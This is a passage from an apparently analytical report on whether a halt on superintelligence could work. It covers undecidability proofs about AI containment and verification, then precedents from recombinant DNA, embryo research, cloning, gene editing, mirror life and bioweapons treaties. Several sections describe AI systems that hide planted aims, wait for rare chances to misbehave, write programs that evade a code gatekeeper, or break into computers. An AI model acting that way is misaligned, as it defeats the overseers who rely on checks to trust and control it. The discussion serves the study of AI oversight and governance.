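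It follows that no general procedure can tell whether a program ever leaks a secret, or whether it always obeys its user. Alfonseca and colleagues add that nobody may even know when superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is also a property of a program's behaviour. Legislators therefore couldn't have a perfect test for it. But people use calculators even though there is no perfect test for whether a program adds numbers correctly.

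Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check. It is less clear whether the theorem covers safety, because whether an action harms anybody depends on the world as well as on the program. Fox (2024) argues in the preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether a machine has traits such as being contained or moral, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible.

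### One proof about one program

The main reply to these proofs is that nobody needs to check every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems do what their specifications require. Programmers can also write code so that it is easy to verify, and a superintelligence doesn't have to execute arbitrary subroutines.

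"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" uses busy beavers to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse, but the example has since come to illustrate this reply. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and recognising one is undecidable in general. The best five-state machine known, which dates from 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that about 40 others never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the 1989 machine was the busy beaver. These programs are far smaller than any AI, yet settling them took 35 years, and the six-state case is still open.

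So a proof that a particular superintelligence is safe isn't ruled out, but that doesn't mean anyone could find one. CSER grants that real systems may be too complicated to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk. Today's frontier models are not designed to be easy to verify, and their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line.

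### What it takes to build for provability

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, try to describe a system whose alignment can be proved. They suppose there is a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for every AI whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. They propose to avoid this problem by building systems only from components with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties.

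A simple neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. It has finitely many possible inputs, but too many to test them all, since a text of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows more than 10^240. Melo and colleagues therefore have the judge check each output before the system returns it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless dummy output instead, so everything it returns is guaranteed to have the judge's approval.

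A language model needs one more restriction. It writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so operators impose a maximum length. The same problem arises with agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly, feed the results back in and carry out actions along the way. Each call finishes, but the loop may not, and the judge has approved only the individual calls. Melo and colleagues therefore put a counter on the whole system, which forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps (about 10^24), roughly a third of the number of arithmetic operations used to train DeepSeek-R1.

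They also suggest giving the system a reason to stop by subtracting a penalty that grows with time from its reward. If the maximum reward is 100 and the penalty starts at 1 and doubles every hour, then after seven hours the penalty is 128, and the system can only lose by continuing. But unlike the counter, this works only if the system really pursues the reward it was given, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

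This approach has considerable drawbacks. The system can't run indefinitely, so it can't be an agent that manages a power grid or keeps working on a problem until it is solved. Nobody has written the judge, which would require putting human values into mathematical form, a task Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already done. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time could also approve a hundred harmless steps that add up to a harmful plan. Nor does halting make a program safe, since harm_humans() in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also halts. Despite their title, Melo and colleagues say that their construction only makes the alignment question decidable, which they distinguish from solving it, and that answering it may still take impractically long.

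### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about one system might also stop applying as soon as the system changes. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes this its main objection to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that one can in principle check a single finite machine by brute force, even if nobody could ever complete the check, as with the roughly 10^44 positions in chess. But an AI that improves itself keeps becoming a different machine, and no procedure can establish that a property holds for all finite machines.

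Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to the changes themselves. If a rule for self-modification turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, then under mild conditions no procedure can tell for every program whether the next modification will keep it safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes in the preprint that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

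That conclusion is too strong. Let "safe" mean that a program always gives an answer and never answers 100, and let each modification add 1 to every answer. This modification can make a safe program unsafe, since it turns a program that always answers 99 into one that always answers 100. But a program that starts out always answering 101 will move on to 102, then 103, and so on, changing forever without becoming unsafe. Even if no procedure can decide safety for every program, it doesn't follow that no proof can establish it for a particular one. The same inference fails in the original containment argument. A real system might, for instance, adopt a change only after a small, fixed checker has verified a proof that the change is safe.

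The same idea answers much of Gumbau Mezquita's argument about supervision. The argument is that an AI supervisor must be at least as expressive as the AI it supervises, so it needs a supervisor itself, and so on without end. But checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a weak supervisor could require the stronger system to supply a proof and reject anything that comes without one. It is still unclear whether anybody could write the rule that the proofs are about, which is the same difficulty as with the judge.

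The preprint makes a stronger argument about testing, the obvious fallback. For any finite set of tests, some program passes them all and misbehaves on every other input. This assumes that the tests are fixed in advance, so an inspector can weaken the argument by choosing them at random. If a program misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. But they will almost certainly miss a program that misbehaves on one input in a billion, and a system that waits for a rare opportunity would behave that way.

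### Checking what an AI writes

Companies already have to decide from the code whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. Pérez-Acle's preprint is about which rules a gatekeeper can enforce when it may approve or reject a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no body of evidence can show that every safe program is safe. For the rules "publish the same report whatever the secret is" and "eventually answer every request", evidence can't identify every program that complies or every program that doesn't. For example, watching alone can't prove that a program will never answer a request, because a customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow.

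Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

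A time limit on programs makes every case decidable, but only slowly. A program allowed to run for an hour can use that time to compute the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then do the opposite. To be right about every program, the gatekeeper therefore needs about as long as it would take to run the program in a sealed environment and observe it. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, because a program with 300 bits of memory, about as much as 38 letters of text, has some 10^90 possible states.

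These proofs concern worst cases. According to Pérez-Acle's abstract, simulations on 2.2 million random programs show that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence with aims of its own, which might be writing the adversarial programs. The gatekeeper can still stay safe by refusing anything it can't certify, and Pérez-Acle works out when it can do this while still allowing every program it must allow. But a company that refuses every program it can't certify will sell a less capable product than a competitor that takes chances, and this commercial pressure seems a more realistic danger than the undecidability that causes it.

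*Impossibility Results in AI* marks Rice's theorem and the containment theorem as proven and classes both under deduction, the mechanism that limits perfect certainty about facts. The two 2026 preprints came out after the survey but would mostly belong in the same category. The survey also notes a proof of the broader claim that AI is uncontrollable, but that proof is not fully rigorous and holds only "under degenerate conditions". The survey concludes that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a fair summary of this literature if it means guarantees for every possible system.

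### From no guarantee to no superintelligence

The argument that these theorems will lead to a halt depends, roughly, on all four of these premises: the theorems cover the systems that companies will build, the companies accept this, they won't build a superintelligence without a guarantee that it is safe, and everyone else who could build one reasons the same way.

The theorems don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Nobody can guarantee the safety of today's frontier models, but that is because there is no mathematical definition of harm for a proof to use, and because a model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no one chose individually. Advocates of a halt would do better to rely on these reasons than on the theorems, although unlike the theorems, they may be temporary.

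A builder can also accept every theorem and still reject the inference without error, as CSER does. Not everyone who thinks the impossibility is real and general concludes that building should stop. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint, claims that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, one bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it is safe. Yao lists three responses: limit what AI can do, look for new approaches to safety, or proceed despite a risk that nobody can eliminate. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably, and proposes, as its title indicates, a way to live with that unpredictability.

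The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people don't build things without a guarantee of safety. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet their companies kept building AI. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that billions of programs run on connected machines without any proof that opening an app won't set off events that end in a nuclear war. Regulators don't ask for certainty even for far more dangerous machines. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

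Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this everyday kind of safety would extend to a superintelligence. They may well be right, since nobody can recall a superintelligence after the first accident. But that is a claim about the size of the risk, and undecidability has no bearing on it. In the example of two rivals, what each side should do depended on whether the probability of catastrophe was above about 2%, and then above about 9%. The theorems show at most that nobody can be certain the probability is zero, which leaves open whether it is one in a billion or one in two.

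Finally, every organisation that could build a superintelligence has to be persuaded to stop. If there were ten, and each had a 90% chance of being persuaded, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would stop would be only about 35%. In reality they would influence one another, which could raise or lower that chance. An organisation that fully accepts the danger may still build a superintelligence if it expects a rival to do so.

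The theorems do matter for proposals, such as the *Statement on Superintelligence*, that would end a halt once scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. If "safely" required one procedure that could check any AI, the halt would never end. But scientists agree about the safety of many things without that sort of proof, and the theorems wouldn't stop them from agreeing about a particular design.

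### Evidence short of proof

If the size of the risk is what matters, evidence about its size might change minds. Repeated failure of alignment methods under agreed tests would be such evidence. Companies, governments and critics might choose a set of models with known defects, such as a planted aim that the model has been trained to conceal. They would agree beforehand which methods are supposed to remove the defects and how often a method may fail before it counts as refuted. An outside body would then run the tests and repeat them on more capable models as these appeared.

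It is easier to show statistically that a method fails than that it works. Suppose a company claims that its method leaves the planted aim in place in at most 1% of models. If 3 out of 20 models still have it, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a result that bad would occur only about once in a thousand times if the claim were true. To support the claim to the usual 95% standard, the company would need to test about 300 models without a single failure. For a failure rate of at most one in a million, it would need about three million. Evidence that current methods don't work could therefore arrive years before anybody could have good evidence that they do.

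Such evidence has limits too. It would discredit only the methods tested, and a company can always say its next method is different. It would also work only if the defects in the test resembled those that training produces by accident, and critics on both sides would dispute whether they did. Engineers also tend to treat a failure as something to fix. When companies paused some of their training in 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, they did so to add safeguards and carry on. To support a longer halt, the tests would have to show that failures persist after repeated attempts to fix them, and preferably that they get worse as models improve.

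A voluntary halt requires persuading every organisation able to build a superintelligence, including the least worried. A legal halt requires persuading the governments that have power over those organisations, so it can bind a company whose managers remain unconvinced. In either case, a side that fears the danger still wants to know that its rival fears it too, so it isn't enough for each side to see the evidence privately. Test results that scientists from rival companies and countries produced together would therefore be worth more than stronger results that one company kept to itself.

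## Pauses and limits in biology, 1974 to 2026

In 1974 a group of American biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Nobody had evidence that the experiments had hurt anyone. The pause lasted seven months and is still the best-known case of scientists stopping their own research. Biologists have since tried to limit how long anyone may grow a human embryo, and to stop people from cloning humans, editing genes that children inherit, and building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

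### The 1974 letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already called off an experiment of his own. His student Janet Mertz planned to join a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals to a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, a worried instructor telephoned Berg and talked him out of it, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997).

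Berg lost his lead because he stopped while others continued. The history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that his restraint gave an opportunity to Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who spliced genes into *E. coli* in 1973 without using animal viruses. They then did the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, a graduate student who knew why Mertz had stopped. Berg heard about the frog experiment only when it was finished, and was upset.

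The new method was so simple that scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), they asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

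- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, if they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, asked scientists to defer some experiments, but only to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria. It acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter.

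### Asilomar and the rules that replaced the pause

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, 60 of them from outside the United States, along with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. They concluded, over some loud objections, that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

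| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into the safest available bacteria | Also no sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Also gloves, lower air pressure indoors, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
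| High | Anything that might produce a severely dangerous organism | Also airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

A few kinds of experiment remained off limits: those that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, used toxin genes, or grew more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The weakened bacteria were the main new idea. Under the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976, the middle grade of these bacteria had to be weak enough that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 would survive if it spilled. The rules therefore also required physical barriers.

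Officials soon relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA research. By January 1980 the NIH had lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with a common strain of *E. coli* that was used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, good high schools were teaching them, and nobody had documented any hazard to public health.

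### Why laboratories complied

Many scientists protested the letter, and some thought the danger was imaginary, but they complied anyway. This suggests that a halt doesn't need everyone to share the fear behind it. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly called the hazards conjecture and complained about the later rules. When investigators interviewed the researchers in his laboratory, none of them said he had broken those rules.

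Scientists also gave up little by complying. The conference was only months away, and they had plenty of permitted experiments to do in the meantime. The technique was barely a year old, and only a small community of laboratories used it, many relying on an enzyme that Boyer's laboratory supplied. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money. It helped that the people asking for the pause would have done the experiments themselves.

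It is less certain that everyone observed the pause. Berg and Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, say that everyone did, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Cook-Deegan says only that there are no known violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, and bacteria from an experiment that broke the pause would have looked like any others.

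A breach of the later rules shows how easily an earlier breach could have gone unnoticed. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene for insulin using a carrier that the NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich had apparently confused the two steps, because he heard the news third-hand by telephone. His laboratory knew by 4 February that the carrier was not certified, but kept working with the bacteria for about a month before destroying them. A reporter at *Science* made the breach public at the end of September. Two investigations ended with no further action, and the carrier turned out to be safer than the permitted ones.

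The other known breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. American rules covered his experiments even though he did them abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

The pause also ended with the research being allowed to resume, as its organisers had hoped. Berg (2004) explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the participants had a stake in the science moving forward and did not want outsiders to write the rules. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. It is much easier to persuade people to stop for seven months so that they can carry on with fewer restrictions afterwards than to get them to give up their field.

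Scientists also did the experiments, cautiously at first, and learned that the danger was small. This is hard to copy with superintelligence. Biologists could rely on a weakened bacterium to stay weak. AI developers can study weaker systems behind barriers, but if a system is harmless because it lacks ability, they learn little from it about one that far exceeds the best humans. If the first serious accident cannot be undone, adjusting the rules after each experiment may be too late.

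### The 14-day limit on embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that no laboratory should grow a human embryo for more than 14 days. At about that point the first trace of the body's axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it through laws or guidelines.

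When peers debated a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, Lord Hunt cited Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research as a precedent for settling a moral question before the technology arrives. He said that embryos could be kept alive for only two days when Warnock proposed the limit (Hansard, 2026). The true figure was higher, since Robert Edwards's team had grown human embryos for about five days by 1971, but the limit was still longer than researchers could keep embryos alive.

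For three decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos hardly restricted research, because no one could keep embryos alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit, and pressure to change it rose quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer growth off its list of prohibited research, leaving it to case-by-case review. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British authority that licenses embryo research did the same in late 2024, though only Parliament can change the law there. Scientists have also learned to make structures from stem cells that resemble embryos, and laws about embryos may not cover them.

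No laboratory has reported growing a human embryo past 14 days, and doing so in Britain would be a crime. But the 14-day limit faced no real test until 2016, when researchers came close to crossing it. In 2021, the field's main professional body stopped treating the limit as absolute. This matters for superintelligence because a ban that held only until someone could build it would achieve nothing.

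Who had to comply also mattered. Britain licensed every laboratory that worked on human embryos, whoever funded it, while the United States relied on federal funding to control research. US regulations required a national ethics board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it, and the funding ended when the board lapsed in 1980. Private clinics carried on. Cook-Deegan concludes that by refusing to pay for the research, the government lost the ability to control or even monitor it. The NIH could use its funding to enforce the recombinant DNA rules because most of the scientists depended on that funding.

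### Human cloning

Bans on human cloning had to restrain people who could at least attempt it, but few of them had a good reason to try. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. The UN General Assembly called for a ban in 2005, in a nonbinding declaration that many countries voted against. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own.

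Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. In 2002 the company Clonaid claimed that one had been born, but it never produced any evidence. A cloned child would look like any other child, and outsiders could confirm the cloning only by comparing the child's DNA with the donor's. The lack of a verified case therefore doesn't prove that no one has cloned a human, though anyone who succeeded would probably want to be known for it.

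People have lost very little because of the ban. Cook-Deegan, writing for the commission that advised President Clinton on cloning, found it hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to clone a person. Infertile couples usually have other options, and the procedure still wastes many embryos. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into surrogate mothers and got two healthy monkeys. Anyone who tried this with people would need many women to accept a high risk of miscarriage, which would be a formidable obstacle even without the ban.

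### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes is easier than cloning, and some people want it. A person whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes to their children, so biologists restricted such editing long before they could do it well. Cook-Deegan reports that by 1997 Germany had made it a crime, Britain would not license it, and the American advisory committee said it would "not at present entertain" proposals, which left the committee free to consider them later.

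CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing method, arrived in 2012 and put those restrictions under pressure. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that editing embryos for pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it, but they had no power to punish anyone who went ahead.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval and had other people take the volunteers' blood tests. He also hid the nature of the work from some of the medical staff involved. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine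 illegally. He left prison in 2022.

The norm against heritable gene editing deterred nearly everyone, but it did not stop He Jiankui, who needed only a small team, common equipment and a few couples who wanted children. Some foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning and did not stop him. The public found out after the twins were born, because a journalist found his trial registration and he was preparing to publicise the result. Someone who didn't want credit might have stayed hidden for longer. Punishment may deter imitators, but it could not undo the edits, and it would be of little use against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

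The scientific consensus has held since then, but it faces more organised opposition. In May 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. That year investors also funded companies that want to pursue it. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million and says it will not try to produce a pregnancy unless its research shows that the method is safe. Another, Manhattan Genomics, also aims to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew this provision every year, and it does not stop private laboratory research.

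The limit on changing inherited DNA has already moved for some treatments. Cook-Deegan noted in 1997 that doctors had a defensible proposal for preventing diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The treatment would change inherited DNA, and German law would have blocked it without protecting anyone from an identifiable harm. Britain legalised a treatment of this kind in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after it. Even a sensible exception like this can make the next one easier to request.

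### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked that nobody create mirror life, which is the request most like a ban on superintelligence. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form for its proteins and the opposite form for the sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse form of each of these molecules.

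Organisms mostly recognise molecules by their shape, so human immune defences might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it found enough usable nutrients, it might spread through soil, plants, animals and people. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards it. They asked funders not to pay for attempts, and asked that nobody build one, even with safeguards designed into it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

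By the end of 2025 this had led to much discussion and some support, but no binding treaty. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester to consider what to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Few of them disputed that creating a living mirror bacterium would be a bad idea, but they found it harder to agree on the steps before it. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build such proteins inside a cell, would make them much easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. Any ban on superintelligence would likewise have to settle which steps towards it are still acceptable.

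For mirror life, the answers to the four questions are about as favourable as they could be. It doesn't exist, so nobody has to give it up. Only a few laboratories have the skills to work towards it. They would need unusual mirror-image ingredients, so funders and suppliers could notice the work, although a determined group could make its own ingredients. The world would lose little by not building it, as long as the useful mirror-image molecules stay legal.

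Superintelligence doesn't exist yet either, but the prize for building it is much larger. In the earlier example of two rivals, if the prize for building alone were 1 instead of 10, building would stop being tempting at a risk of about 1% instead of about 9%. A laboratory that made the first mirror bacterium would win attention and perhaps some useful chemistry, but it would not expect to dominate the economy. No large company has made building one its stated goal. Also, no one has yet been able to defy the request on mirror life, just as no one could defy the 14-day limit in 1984.

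### Whether money explains the successes

A sceptic might say that these limits held only because little money was at stake, and most of the record fits that view. Nobody was selling cloned children or 15-day-old embryos. In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well on newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest had entered many of them.

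The history of recombinant DNA partly tests whether a pause can survive the prospect of profit, because some of the scientists who paused could already foresee making money. In spring 1974 *The New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford in June, a month before the letter he had signed was published. The pause did not prevent the university from applying for a patent that November. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. The pause held despite the prospect of profit, though there were no actual profits yet.

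Once firms were racing for a product, they looked for ways around the rules. Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976. Cloning the natural human gene for insulin required a laboratory at the highest level of containment, and Boyer didn't want to work in one. Genentech instead had chemists build an artificial gene, which the NIH rules did not restrict in the same way, and in 1978 its bacteria produced insulin. The firm broke no rule, and its method was arguably safer, since it did not involve unknown fragments of animal DNA. A limit on training compute would give AI companies a similar incentive to find methods that need less compute, but there is no reason to expect that those methods would be safer.

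Money probably also helped to loosen the rules. "Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate" attributes the change both to new findings suggesting that bacteria would struggle to use natural animal genes and to growing political support for deregulation and private ownership. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered, because experience did show that the danger was small, which was a reason to loosen the rules anyway.

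He Jiankui's case shows that keeping large sums out of a field doesn't guarantee restraint, because one ambitious scientist was enough to break it. The objection therefore doesn't explain every case, but it is a serious warning about AI. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists features that seem to have helped people give up technologies in the past. One is a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Maas finds this feature weaker or absent for AI. A chemist can sell a mirror-image drug without making a mirror cell, whereas AI companies sell the models they build on the way to superintelligence, and the revenue helps to pay for the next model.

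## Treaties on biological and nuclear weapons

Governments want weapons for reasons that have little to do with profit, and a government that gives one up has to worry that its rivals have kept theirs. Two treaties dealt with that worry differently. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned all biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required inspections to check that the other members weren't making any. The Soviet Union was an original member of both treaties. It violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, and outsiders argued for more than a decade about whether it had done so.

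### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The legality of a flask of anthrax therefore depends on whether it is for testing a vaccine or making a bomb. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

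The United States lost little by signing the ban, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers thought that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet government evidently saw more use in them. In April 1974, two years after signing, it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian agency that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. It had five main research institutes working for the military, three pilot plants, and five factories that could make either civilian products or weapons.

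One of Biopreparat's aims was to engineer microbes that antibiotics couldn't kill. Three months after the agency was founded, Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off such work, but the letter had no power over a secret military programme.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later defected, has said he believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991. If his colleagues believed the same, they were in something like the assurance game described earlier, but had no way to confirm that the Americans were complying. This is one man's account, though, and many people in a programme of that size had their own reasons to keep it going.

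### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. The first report in the West came six months later, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Wampler and Blanton recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001) that American analysts then went back to the satellite images and intercepts they had held since that spring. Now that they knew what to look for, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

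Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out. Experts disagreed about the explanation, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, but the evidence did not convince him. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the facts supported the Soviet explanation.

He changed his mind after two visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used gravestones, autopsy notes, a list of families due compensation, and interviews with relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) confirmed 66 deaths. It also mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about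 four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

The wind direction dates the release to Monday 2 April. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, starting that day, and the first person fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line of cases only on the Monday, and it seldom blew that way again that month. People involved in the programme later explained that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

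Even this didn't prove that anyone had broken the treaty. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had been released, which could have come from permitted research on defence. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, which would have meant production for weapons, and Alibek agreed with them. Scientists with access to the city could establish where the anthrax came from, but the size of the programme became known only because people with inside knowledge revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted the breach to President Bush in February 1992 ("We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush") and to the public that May.

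By then Biopreparat was 18 years old. After the accident, Soviet officials had built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States didn't learn the plant's full extent until an American team visited in 1995. Russia's defence ministry continued to deny the Sverdlovsk release. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reprint, one of the ministry's generals suggested that saboteurs had staged the release to discredit the laboratory.

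### Why the talks on inspection failed

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise text that would have required governments to declare certain sites and allowed inspectors to visit some of them. More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part were ready to use it as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the United States rejected it and, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association, refused to endorse further talks.

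Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, explained why in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). The protocol was modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so firms make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Governments can list every such plant, and any plant not on the list looks suspicious. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do some weapons work. The United States had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept opening, closing and moving. Any list would be close to a random sample of these sites, and inspectors would visit only some of the sites listed.

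Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 500 of them, and receives 25 inspections a year. Inspectors would then see 0.25 percent of the laboratories annually. If every laboratory were equally likely to be inspected, the average wait for a visit to the weapons laboratory would be 400 years. A country that was cheating would be unlikely to declare that laboratory, which would make a visit even less likely.

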